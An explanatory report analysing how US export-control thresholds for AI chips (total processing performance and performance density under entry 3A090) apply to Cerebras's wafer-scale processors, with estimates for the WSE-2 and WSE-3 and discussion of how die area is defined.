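# How US Export-Control Performance Metrics Apply to Wafer-Scale Processors

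## Wafer-scale processors and the US chip rules

A wafer-scale processor is a single computer chip that takes up most of a silicon wafer, the thin disc on which factories build chips. An ordinary chip is a small piece of a wafer. Cerebras Systems, a California company, makes the best-known wafer-scale processors and sells them inside its own computers for training and running AI models.

The United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips. Its rules classify them mainly by how much arithmetic one chip can do per second and by that amount divided by the area of its silicon. Both measures apply to a single chip, whatever its size. The Cerebras chip is a difficult case for these rules because it covers about 46,000 square millimetres, more than fifty times the area of a large ordinary chip.

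### From wafer to die

Chip factories work on wafers 300 millimetres across. A machine called a scanner shines light through a patterned mask to print a small rectangle of circuitry on the wafer, then prints the same rectangle again and again until copies fill the wafer. The factory repeats the process for dozens of layers. A saw then cuts along the narrow strips between the rectangles, separating the wafer into pieces called dies. The factory tests the dies, discards the faulty ones and puts the good ones into packages that connect them to a circuit board.

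A conventional die has to fit inside the field where the scanner's optics give a sharp image, which measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. In practice, large dies stop at roughly 800 square millimetres. To use more silicon, designers put several dies side by side in one package, as Nvidia did with its B200 AI processor. The share-sale prospectus of Cerebras (2026) gives the combined silicon area of a B200 package as about 1,600 square millimetres, which is two dies close to the limit.

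Defects are another reason to make dies small. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory leaves an average of one fatal flaw, randomly placed, per ten square centimetres of wafer. A die of one square centimetre would have no fatal flaws about 90% of the time. For a die of eight square centimetres, near the scanner's limit, that falls to about 45%. A die the size of the Cerebras chip, 462 square centimetres, would have 46 fatal flaws on average, so the chance of it having none is effectively zero.

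Cerebras makes a single chip from each wafer instead of cutting it into many. The scanner still prints the same rectangular pattern field by field, but extra wiring crosses the strips where a saw would normally cut, connecting the rectangles into one circuit. Cerebras then cuts one square, about 215 millimetres on a side, from the wafer. A chip that large will certainly have defects, so the design has to tolerate them. The chip has hundreds of thousands of identical small processors, called cores, including spares, and the wiring routes around the defective ones.

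The advantage of wafer-scale processors is speed. Communication within a chip is thousands of times faster than communication between chips, according to the founders' letter in the Cerebras prospectus, and AI work involves moving a lot of data. The founders also acknowledge that every earlier attempt to commercialise wafer-scale chips had failed.

Cerebras calls its processor the Wafer-Scale Engine and delivered its first systems in 2020. Only the second and third generations, the WSE-2 and WSE-3, matter for the current rules.

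| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Area | 46,225 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Cores | 850,000 | 900,000 |
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | 40 GB | 44 GB |
| Advertised peak performance | about 62.5 petaflops | 125 petaflops |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. When Cerebras (2024) launched the WSE-3, it advertised 125 petaflops and twice the performance of the WSE-2, so the 62.5 petaflops given for the older chip is half the WSE-3 figure. These marketing figures include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The export rules don't count those, so the figure that applies under the rules is lower.

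The computers built around these chips are the CS-2, which holds a WSE-2, and the CS-3 and CS-4, which both hold a WSE-3. The CS-4 came out in August 2026. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that Cerebras kept the same 5 nm silicon and doubled its clock speed by supplying much more power and better cooling. This doubles peak arithmetic performance, but on-chip memory stays at 44 GB because the number of memory cells on the wafer has not changed. The chip's area is also unchanged. This complicates applying a performance threshold to the WSE-3, because the same silicon runs at two different speeds depending on the machine it is in.

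### Licences, the control list and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of commercial goods with possible military uses. A licence is the bureau's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter tells BIS what the item is, who will receive it and what they will do with it, and BIS approves the transaction, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The regulations also cover a later reexport from one foreign country to another, and a transfer to someone else within the same foreign country.

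A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, because the chips stay in the country. This holds even if a foreign company buys the chips and uses them from abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Cerebras and its Emirati partner G42 put their first two joint supercomputers in California.

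BIS tightened the rules in November 2026, but only for large data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to such a data centre and that the centre supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau.

Whether an item needs a licence depends first on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, describes what it covers, and states the reason for control and the destinations that require a licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs marked ".z" to nine other entries for such goods that already belong there, for example because they also encrypt data. In all these cases, a machine's classification depends on the chip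 inside it. Cerebras ships its wafers inside complete computers, so an exporter of a CS-3 has to start with the performance figures for the WSE-3, the wafer inside it.

The next factor is the destination country. BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can belong to several. Group A:5 contains close partners. The D groups reflect specific concerns, with D:1 covering national security, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 arms embargoes. China is in D:5. The AI chip rules require a licence for destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6.

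The United Arab Emirates was not in D:1 or D:5. It came under the chip rules because it was in D:4, the missile group, which has nothing to do with AI. In July 2026 BIS moved it from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). That would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS wrote a special provision to keep it, with an exemption for the Emirati government and for companies on an approved list. BIS can therefore override the country-group default for one country or even one firm.

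A company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. For example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany still needs one.

An exporter that needs a licence may still be granted one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the chip controls to more countries, it adopted a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered destinations and a presumption of denial for Macau and group D:5. Licence exceptions also allow exporters to ship without an individual application if they meet set conditions.

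### The thresholds in 3A090

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation and summed over all its processing units. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres, treated for now as the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon.

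The entry has two tiers, .a for the most powerful chips and .b for the ones just below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction from February of that year, reprints the entry with these thresholds:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
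| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip needs to meet only one row. The first row has no area requirement, so a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 is in tier .a whatever its area. The other rows are aimed at less powerful but compact chips. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches the density of 5.92 needed for tier .a only if its applicable area is about 270 square millimetres or less, a third of the largest ordinary die. If its area is larger than that but no more than 500 square millimetres, it is in tier .b, and above 500 it is in neither tier.

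With a TPP limit alone, a designer could divide one forbidden chip into several permitted ones for the buyer to wire together again. The density rows address this because dividing a chip lowers the TPP of each piece but leaves its density about the same. However, they don't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density.

Entry 3A090 applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 only if its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. It therefore does not cover a gaming graphics card with a TPP of 3,000, but it can cover a data-centre chip with the same performance figures. Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more are also covered, although a licence exception may be available for them. Cerebras sells to data centres, so it does not benefit from the exclusion for chips below 4,800.

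Tier .b items need a licence for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. For tier .a, BIS wrote a worldwide licence requirement into the control list in January 2025, under the AI Diffusion Rule. The incoming administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. By its own account, BIS went on applying the requirement only to D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations and to companies with headquarters or a parent in D:5 or Macau. For a year and a half, the control list therefore included a licence requirement for other countries, such as France, that the government did not intend to enforce.

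The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, cleared this up by formally rescinding the worldwide requirement. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chips being passed on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting duties.

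Recent amendments appear to have left the thresholds unchanged, so the four rows in the table still stand as of December 2026. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) revised 3A090 by replacing a date in a note about chip factories and packaging firms. The November rule changed the same note again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a list of that rule's changes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes no new TPP or density threshold for a chip. It does include a further use of TPP in the remote-access control, which applies above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, equal to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold.

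### The rules by date

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them.
- October 2023: BIS replaces the original 3A090 test with tiers .a and .b and extends the controls to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule and, a day later, a rule making chip factories presume that advanced chips belong in tier .a.
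- January 2026: BIS moves certain chip exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- July 2026: BIS moves the United Arab Emirates to group A:5 and exempts its government and approved companies from AI chip licences.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access through overseas data centres, adds five countries and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The thresholds in 3A090 have applied to one chip at a time throughout. If the silicon of a WSE-3 were cut into 58 dies of ordinary size, each would have roughly a fifty-eighth of the total TPP. Left whole, the same transistors doing the same work count as a single chip with all of the TPP. Performance density is nearly the same in both cases because TPP and area grow together.

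## Total processing performance of a whole wafer

Running an AI model consists mostly of repeating one calculation, the multiply-accumulate, trillions of times. It multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. TPP measures how many multiply-accumulates a chip could do each second, weighted by the length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the measure under that name in October 2023 and defined it in the technical notes to entry 3A090.

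### The formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the integrated circuit

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula doubles it because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Data sheets usually include the doubling, so an exporter can often multiply the bit length by the published speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part).

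The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. The length of the running total does not matter, so multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the results in 32 bits counts as a 16-bit operation.

Bit length is in the formula because AI chips can trade precision for speed. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the limit counted only operations, the same chip would look twice as powerful in its 8-bit mode, and a limit set for 8-bit chips would be too high for a chip that worked only at 16 bits. Multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the difference. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

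The cancellation is only approximate, because a circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs much less than a quarter of the space of one for 16-bit numbers. A designer who favours short numbers can therefore get more TPP out of the same silicon. When a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them.

The speed in the formula is a theoretical peak, which assumes that every unit is busy in every clock cycle. Real programs fall short of it, some far short, but an exporter can calculate the peak without running anything. Under the technical notes, the peak is presumed to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its published material.

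### The WSE-2

Each core on a Cerebras wafer performs a fixed number of multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, so the wafer's peak throughput is the number of cores times the operations each core performs per cycle times the clock speed.

Total processing performance is calculated at the bit length that gives the highest result. *TensorFlow as a DSL for stencil-based computation* (2022), which used the first-generation wafer, reports that one core can do four multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit numbers, two if it multiplies in 16 bits and adds in 32, or one entirely in 32 bits. Multiplying each rate by the bit length of the inputs gives 64, 32 and 32, so the figure to use is the one for pure 16-bit arithmetic.

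The WSE-2 kept the same four-wide arithmetic unit, according to the computing news site The Next Platform. For the other two numbers, *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives 850,000 cores and a clock of 1.1 GHz, or 1.1 billion cycles per second. The sum is then:

- 850,000 cores × 4 × 1.1 billion = 3,740 trillion multiply-accumulates per second
- 3,740 × 2 = 7,480 teraflops, or about 7.5 petaflops
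- 7,480 × 16 bits = a TPP of about 120,000

The result agrees with a published figure. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, written after Cerebras described the chip at the Hot Chips engineering conference, puts the chip's 16-bit speed at 7,500 teraflops.

### Dense and sparse speed

Cerebras's advertised figure for the WSE-2 is far higher than that because it is a sparse figure. Many of the numbers inside an AI model are zero, or close enough that a developer can set them to zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running total, so a chip that detects zeros can skip those multiplications. Cerebras built its cores to compute only when non-zero data arrives. If nine out of ten values are zero, a core does one multiplication where a simpler chip would do ten, and Cerebras can count all ten in its advertised figure.

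Nvidia's chips also skip zeros, but only in a fixed pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). That caps the gain at a factor of two, so halving Nvidia's sparse figure gives the dense one. Cerebras's cores skip zeros in any arrangement, so the gain has no comparable cap. The multiplier Cerebras advertises depends on how many zeros it chooses to assume.

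The technical notes require the dense value for any chip that processes both sparse and dense matrices, as Cerebras's chips do. The Bureau of Industry and Security left that requirement in place when it corrected other parts of the rule in April 2024. The 125 petaflops at 16 bits that Cerebras advertises for the WSE-3 is not the dense value, so multiplying 125,000 teraflops by 16 gives an incorrect TPP of 2,000,000.

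This provision fits awkwardly with the presumption about manufacturers' claims when the maker publishes no dense figure. For most chips the maker publishes one and the exporter uses it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips, points out that Cerebras publishes none for the WSE-3. Someone who relied only on the company's brochure would arrive at a total processing performance of 2,000,000. The sensible reading is that the presumption covers only dense claims, and that without one the exporter has to calculate the peak from the hardware. Cerebras can do this easily because it knows its own clock speed, but outsiders have to estimate.

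### The WSE-3

The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, and The Next Platform reports that Cerebras widened each core's arithmetic unit from four 16-bit operations per cycle to eight. Each core can also process sixteen 8-bit integers per cycle, which gives the same TPP. The clock speed is uncertain.

If the WSE-3 ran at the WSE-2's 1.1 GHz, its dense peak would be 15.8 petaflops and its TPP about 253,000. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, get almost the same result from the WSE-3's advertised peak of 125 petaflops. They write that Cerebras's figure assumes seven of every eight values are zero, and divide it by eight to get 15.6 petaflops, or a TPP of 250,000.

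Other evidence suggests a lower number. Belli and De Sensi (2026), in *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, programmed a CS-3 and converted their cycle counts to seconds using a nominal clock of 875 MHz. At that speed the calculation is:

- 900,000 cores × 8 × 875 million = 6,300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second
- 6,300 × 2 = 12,600 teraflops, or 12.6 petaflops
- 12,600 × 16 bits = a TPP of about 202,000

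The 12.6 petaflops is almost exactly a tenth of the advertised 125. The Next Platform also divides by ten to remove the effect of sparsity, and Xie and colleagues give ten as the ratio Cerebras used for the WSE-2. This makes the lower estimate somewhat more convincing, since it is based on a clock speed from people who used the machine. However, it does not fit well with Cerebras's statement that the WSE-3 doubled the performance of the WSE-2, because twice 7.5 petaflops is 15. Perhaps Cerebras rounded up to "doubled" for marketing, or perhaps the CS-3 supports a higher clock speed than 875 MHz.

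A TPP between 200,000 and 250,000 is therefore a reasonable estimate. Either end is more than forty times the 4,800 threshold, so the disagreement does not affect the chip's classification.

### The same wafer in a CS-4

The CS-4 runs the WSE-3 design at twice the clock speed, which doubles the TPP of each wafer. ServeTheHome, a server hardware site, reports that Cerebras calls this version the WSE-3 Turbo and rates it at 250 petaflops on highly sparse data. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* gives a dense figure of 25 petaflops, which corresponds to a TPP of 400,000. Doubling the higher estimate of the WSE-3's TPP gives about 500,000.

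The Next Web also cites an estimate by The Register that the clock went from roughly 1.4 GHz to 2.8 GHz. This is hard to reconcile with the dense figure in the same article. With eight operations per cycle in each of 900,000 cores, 2.8 GHz would give about 40 petaflops, while a doubling from 875 MHz to 1.75 GHz would give 25.2 petaflops.

Cerebras's headline figure of 750 petaflops for the CS-4 is for a machine with three wafers, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026). The TPP formula adds up the processing units on one integrated circuit, so each wafer has its own TPP.

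### Wafers and ordinary chips against the threshold

The 4,800 threshold is just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) lists the A100's speed as 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, a TPP of 4,992.

The H100 performs about 1,000 teraflops at 16 bits without sparsity, so its TPP is just under 16,000. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic hardware, so its TPP is the same. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip in their data, has 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, or roughly 56,000. That score is based on the B300's 4-bit speed of around 14 petaflops. Its 16-bit speed would give it a lower score.

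| Chip | Dense peak | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.62 petaops | 8 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | about 1 petaflop | 16 | about 16,000 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 14 petaflops | 4 | about 56,000 | 12 |
| WSE-2 | 7.5 petaflops | 16 | about 120,000 | 25 |
| WSE-3 in a CS-3 | 12.5 to 15.6 petaflops | 16 | 200,000 to 250,000 | 42 to 52 |
| WSE-3 in a CS-4 | 25 to 31 petaflops | 16 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 83 to 104 |

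A WSE-3 at its CS-3 speed has about the same TPP as 13 to 16 H100s or four B300s. That is a modest lead for a chip with more than fifty times the area of an H100. But the 4,800 TPP threshold does not adjust for area, so a wafer full of processors will reach it even if each part of the wafer is slow.

To stay under 4,800, Cerebras would have to run the WSE-3 at about 21 MHz, the clock speed of a desktop computer from around 1990, or keep the normal clock and disable roughly 98% of the cores. A wafer with so few working cores would have no commercial use. Nvidia had to reduce performance much less when it designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply a TPP of about 2,370 for the H20, just below the 2,400 at which paragraph 3A090.b.1 begins. That is around a seventh of the H200's TPP, but customers still wanted to buy the chip.

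If a WSE-3 running at its CS-3 speed were divided into 58 dies of ordinary size, each die would have a TPP of about 3,400 to 4,300. That is below the 4,800 threshold, so the dies' classification would depend on density instead. At the CS-4's clock speed, each die would have a TPP of at least 6,900 and would exceed the threshold on its own.

On this measure, an exporter can't avoid the rules by keeping the wafer whole. A whole Cerebras wafer falls in tier .a at a clock speed at which the same silicon, cut into smaller pieces, might not. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the revised thresholds cover single-wafer processors such as Cerebras's, and the arithmetic strongly supports this conclusion.

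### Disabled and spare cores

All these figures use the number of cores that Cerebras advertises, but the wafer has more. Xie and colleagues report that a WSE-3 has 970,000 physical cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. The other 70,000 are defective or spare.

Programmers see slightly different core counts. Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, show a grid of 762 by 1,172 cores, or 893,064 in total. The gap is wider for the CS-2, for which *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) counts 750,000 user-accessible cores, against the advertised 850,000.

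The formula covers "all processing units on the integrated circuit", but the technical notes do not define a processing unit or address disabled ones. Counting all 970,000 physical cores would raise the WSE-3's TPP by about 8%, to between 216,000 and 270,000. Counting only the cores available to users would lower the WSE-2's TPP from 120,000 to about 106,000.

There is a strong case for leaving out a defective core, because it can't do any multiplications and so its theoretical peak is zero. The case for leaving out a working spare is less clear. It could compute if the wiring reached it, and the notes specify the maximum speed "theoretically possible". But Xie and colleagues describe how Cerebras prepares custom masks for the upper metal layers of each batch of wafers to route around the bad cores. If a core is bypassed in metal, no customer can restore it with a software update, so it seems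 odd to count it. Cores that work but are closed to users probably should count, since the definition doesn't depend on who controls them.

Nvidia's H20 uses the same Hopper design as the H100, but with much of its arithmetic hardware disabled. It is treated as a chip with a TPP of about 2,370, which only makes sense if the disabled hardware doesn't count. BIS therefore seems to exclude permanently disabled units, but it is unclear whether it would also exclude units that the manufacturer could switch back on.

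Clock speed raises a similar problem. *Fast Stencil-Code Computation on a Wafer-Scale Processor* (2020), a paper on Cerebras's first-generation system, notes that theoretical peak performance varies with the number of cores configured, the clock rate and the power settings. This matters in practice because of the CS-4. If the WSE-3 and the WSE-3 Turbo are the same integrated circuit, the manufacturer's highest claim for that circuit is now the CS-4 figure, and a wafer inside an older CS-3 arguably has a TPP of 400,000 even though the machine can't supply the power to reach it. If they are separate products, each keeps its own TPP.

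None of this could bring a Cerebras wafer's TPP close to 4,800, but whether spare cores count could matter for a smaller chip with the same kind of redundancy. A processor with a TPP of 4,700 from its enabled cores, and the same proportion of spares as the WSE-3, would have a TPP of about 5,070 if the spares counted.

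## Performance density and what counts as die area

For a chip with a TPP below 4,800, classification also depends on performance density, which measures how much computing the chip packs into each square millimetre of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The technical notes to 3A090 define the applicable die area as "all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors. A logic die performs computation rather than only storing data. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries current usually stands up from the silicon surface as a thin fin instead of lying flat, and the gate that switches the current wraps around it. This design reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors, so all leading processes of the past decade use it. The WSE-2 and WSE-3 are made on 7 nm and 5 nm processes with non-planar transistors, so the full 46,225 square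 millimetres of each processor counts.

Excluding planar silicon from the die area makes it harder to lower a chip's performance density cheaply. A modern die of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7, which puts it in tier .a. If planar silicon counted, the maker could add 400 square millimetres of it to the package, made with an old, inexpensive process, and lower the density to 2.9. The chip would then fall in neither tier, though it would compute as fast as before.

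### Why BIS added density

The October 2022 rule had no density measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one a year later, explaining in the new rule's introduction that buyers could get around the old limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together matched a restricted one. The bureau had also learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the chips above them.

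The thresholds fit this purpose. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has an area of 811 square millimetres, about the largest an ordinary die can be. If a designer splits it into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and the same density, so each is still in tier .a. If the designer splits it into four, each has a TPP of 1,200 and falls outside the rule, because the density rows start at 1,600. A buyer can still combine these smaller chips but needs more of them, which means more wiring between chips and slower communication.

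### The H20

Nvidia's H20 stays under the density thresholds by combining a TPP of about 2,370 with a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres. Dividing TPP by die area gives the H20 a density of 2.9, compared with about 19 for the H100.

The H20 falls outside both paragraph 3A090.b.1 and paragraph 3A090.b.2. Its density is within the range of 3A090.b.1 (1.6 to below 5.92), but its TPP is below the 2,400 at which that paragraph starts. Paragraph 3A090.b.2 starts at a lower TPP of 1,600, which the H20 reaches, but covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2, which it does not. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until the US government imposed a separate requirement in 2025.

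The large die kept the chip out of both tiers. With the same TPP on a 700-square-millimetre die, the density would be 3.4 and the chip would be in tier .b. On a die smaller than 400 square millimetres, it would be in tier .a. Nvidia was paying for a full-sized die and using only a fraction of its arithmetic hardware. This was wasteful, but the unused part still lowered the density.

### The density of a wafer

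The densities of the Cerebras wafers follow from their estimated TPP. All of these figures carry the uncertainty of the clock speeds behind them.

| Chip | TPP | Applicable die area | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 16,000 | 814 mm² | about 19 |
| WSE-2 | about 120,000 | 46,225 mm² | 2.6 |
| WSE-3 in a CS-3 | 202,000 to 253,000 | 46,225 mm² | 4.4 to 5.5 |
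| WSE-3 in a CS-4 | 400,000 to 500,000 | 46,225 mm² | 8.7 to 10.8 |

The wafers have low performance density. A WSE-3 at its CS-3 speed does about a quarter as much arithmetic per square millimetre as an H100, partly because memory takes up much of the wafer. The WSE-2's performance density is slightly lower than even the H20's.

At its CS-3 speed, the WSE-3 is below the performance density threshold of 5.92 for tier .a. It would reach the threshold at a TPP of about 273,700, which is 5.92 times its area. With eight 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle in each of 900,000 cores, that requires a clock speed of 1.19 GHz. The clock speed would have to rise by 8% if the CS-3 runs at 1.1 GHz, or by 36% if it runs at 875 MHz, as Belli and De Sensi assumed.

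At the CS-4's doubled clock speed, the same wafer is well above the threshold on either estimate. The extra speed takes far more power. Xie and colleagues put a CS-4 rack with three wafers at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or roughly 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 kilowatts for a whole CS-3. A chip's performance density therefore depends on how fast the surrounding system can run it, as well as on how the silicon was made.

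None of this affects the classification of these wafers, because their TPP alone puts them in tier .a. If only the density rows applied, the WSE-2 would be in neither tier, since its density is below 3.2 and its TPP is far above the range of 3A090.b.1. The WSE-3 would be in tier .b in a CS-3 and in tier .a in a CS-4.

A WSE-3 in a CS-3 fits the descriptions of both tier .a and tier .b, because its density is between 3.2 and 5.92 and paragraph 3A090.b.2 has no upper limit on TPP. Tier .b chips can qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, but the wafer is ineligible because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded data-centre items that meet the parameters of tier .a. Under the exception, an exporter to China notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a licence.

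### Diluting density with area

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its performance density. Designers can lower density, which is TPP divided by die area, by adding area, but this does not exempt a full wafer that reaches the TPP threshold, even though a wafer-scale processor has more area than any other chip. To stay below the threshold, a chip of 46,225 square millimetres would need a density below about 0.10, roughly a twenty-fifth of the WSE-2's.

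The four rows of 3A090 together set a TPP ceiling for a data-centre chip of any given area. A chip below that ceiling is in neither tier.

| Applicable die area | TPP ceiling | Density at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 1,600 | 4.0 |
| 600 mm² | 1,920 | 3.2 |
| 814 mm² | 2,400 | 2.9 |
| 1,600 mm² | 2,560 | 1.6 |
| 3,000 mm² | 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 46,225 mm² | 4,800 | 0.10 |

Extra area raises the TPP a chip can have without falling into either tier, but only up to 3,000 square millimetres. A designer could use Cerebras's method of wiring across the saw lines to make a chip from four neighbouring rectangles, about 3,200 square millimetres in all, and give it a TPP of 4,799, about twice that of an H20. Its performance density would be 1.5, so it would be in neither tier.

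It would be a poor use of silicon, though, because the same area cut into four dies of 800 square millimetres could hold four chips with a TPP of just under 2,400 each, also outside both tiers, for a total of nearly 9,600. The larger chip would make sense only if faster communication between the four parts were worth losing half of the total TPP. The TPP ceiling stops rising beyond 3,000 square millimetres, so the limit per square millimetre gets stricter as the chip grows. It is about the strictest for a full wafer, which is about as large as a chip can be.

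BIS's newer policy on China also uses a chip's total performance, regardless of its area. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened case-by-case review to certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within the TPP limit despite a performance density of about 19, while the WSE-3 has a much lower density but a TPP about ten times the limit.

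### Memory and unused silicon

The one-sentence definition of applicable die area left chip makers with questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered some of them in December 2023 in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024), a law firm's note on the FAQs, describes the answers as informative but not binding and advises companies to confirm an answer with BIS before relying on it.

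The Bureau of Industry and Security said that an exporter should count the whole die toward die area, including any SRAM, if its parts can't be separated. This matters for Cerebras, which builds 44 GB of SRAM into each WSE-3. If memory fills half of the wafer, excluding it would double the performance density of a WSE-3 in a CS-3 to between 8.7 and 11, well into the range for tier .a.

For smaller chips, what counts as die area can determine whether a chip falls in a control tier. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 on 600 square millimetres has a density of 3.8 and is in tier .b. If the designer adds 125 square millimetres of memory to the die, the density falls to just under 3.2 and the chip is in neither tier. The added memory is also useful, because many AI programs spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*,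 searched for chip designs that comply with the limits on TPP, device bandwidth and density. Compared with a restricted device, their optimised designs were 4% faster at prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its input, and 27% faster at decoding, in which it generates its output.

The answers do not mention defective or disabled circuits, but the text fairly clearly implies that they count. "All die area" contains no exception for parts that don't work, and a broken core on a wafer is no easier to separate from the rest than a memory cell. The H20 is consistent with this reading, because its performance density is 2.9 only if the disabled parts of the die count as area.

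Disabled hardware thus seems to count towards a chip's area but not its TPP, so every core that a maker permanently disables lowers the density. About 7% of the cores on a WSE-3 are defective or spare. If their share of the area didn't count, the higher density estimate for the CS-3 would rise from 5.5 to about 5.9, almost exactly the threshold for tier .a.

Taken literally, the definition would also count blank silicon that a maker added to a die only to lower its performance density. BIS might object to this, but the wording does not rule it out. Cost is a better safeguard, because a larger die means fewer dies per wafer and more defects in each.

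### Stacked dies and carriers

When a chip stacks logic on logic, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says to count the area of every layer. Stacking two identical dies then doubles both TPP and area, so the density is the same as if they lay side by side. If only the footprint counted, stacking would double the density. High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM beside the processor in most AI chips, doesn't count because BIS treats it as memory, not logic.

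Under these two answers, SRAM on a logic die counts toward die area and a separate DRAM stack doesn't, but neither answer covers SRAM built with non-planar transistors on its own die and bonded to the processor. Under the reasoning BIS gave for DRAM, such a die is memory and should be left out.

Whether a separate SRAM die counts can change a chip's tier. A chip with a TPP of 2,380 might need 400 square millimetres for its arithmetic and 400 for SRAM. On a single die, its density is about 3.0 and it is in neither tier. With the SRAM on a separate die that doesn't count, its density is 5.95 and it is in tier .a. The two versions could have the same transistors and run the same programs at about the same speed. BIS asked for specific examples of stacked chips when it gave its answer, and this would be a good one.

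Many packages also contain a carrier, a slab of silicon with wiring that connects the dies mounted on it. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area, so a passive carrier, which has no transistors, shouldn't count. The answers don't mention carriers by name, but under their guidance for packages that combine several small dies, known as chiplets, exporters count only the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors.

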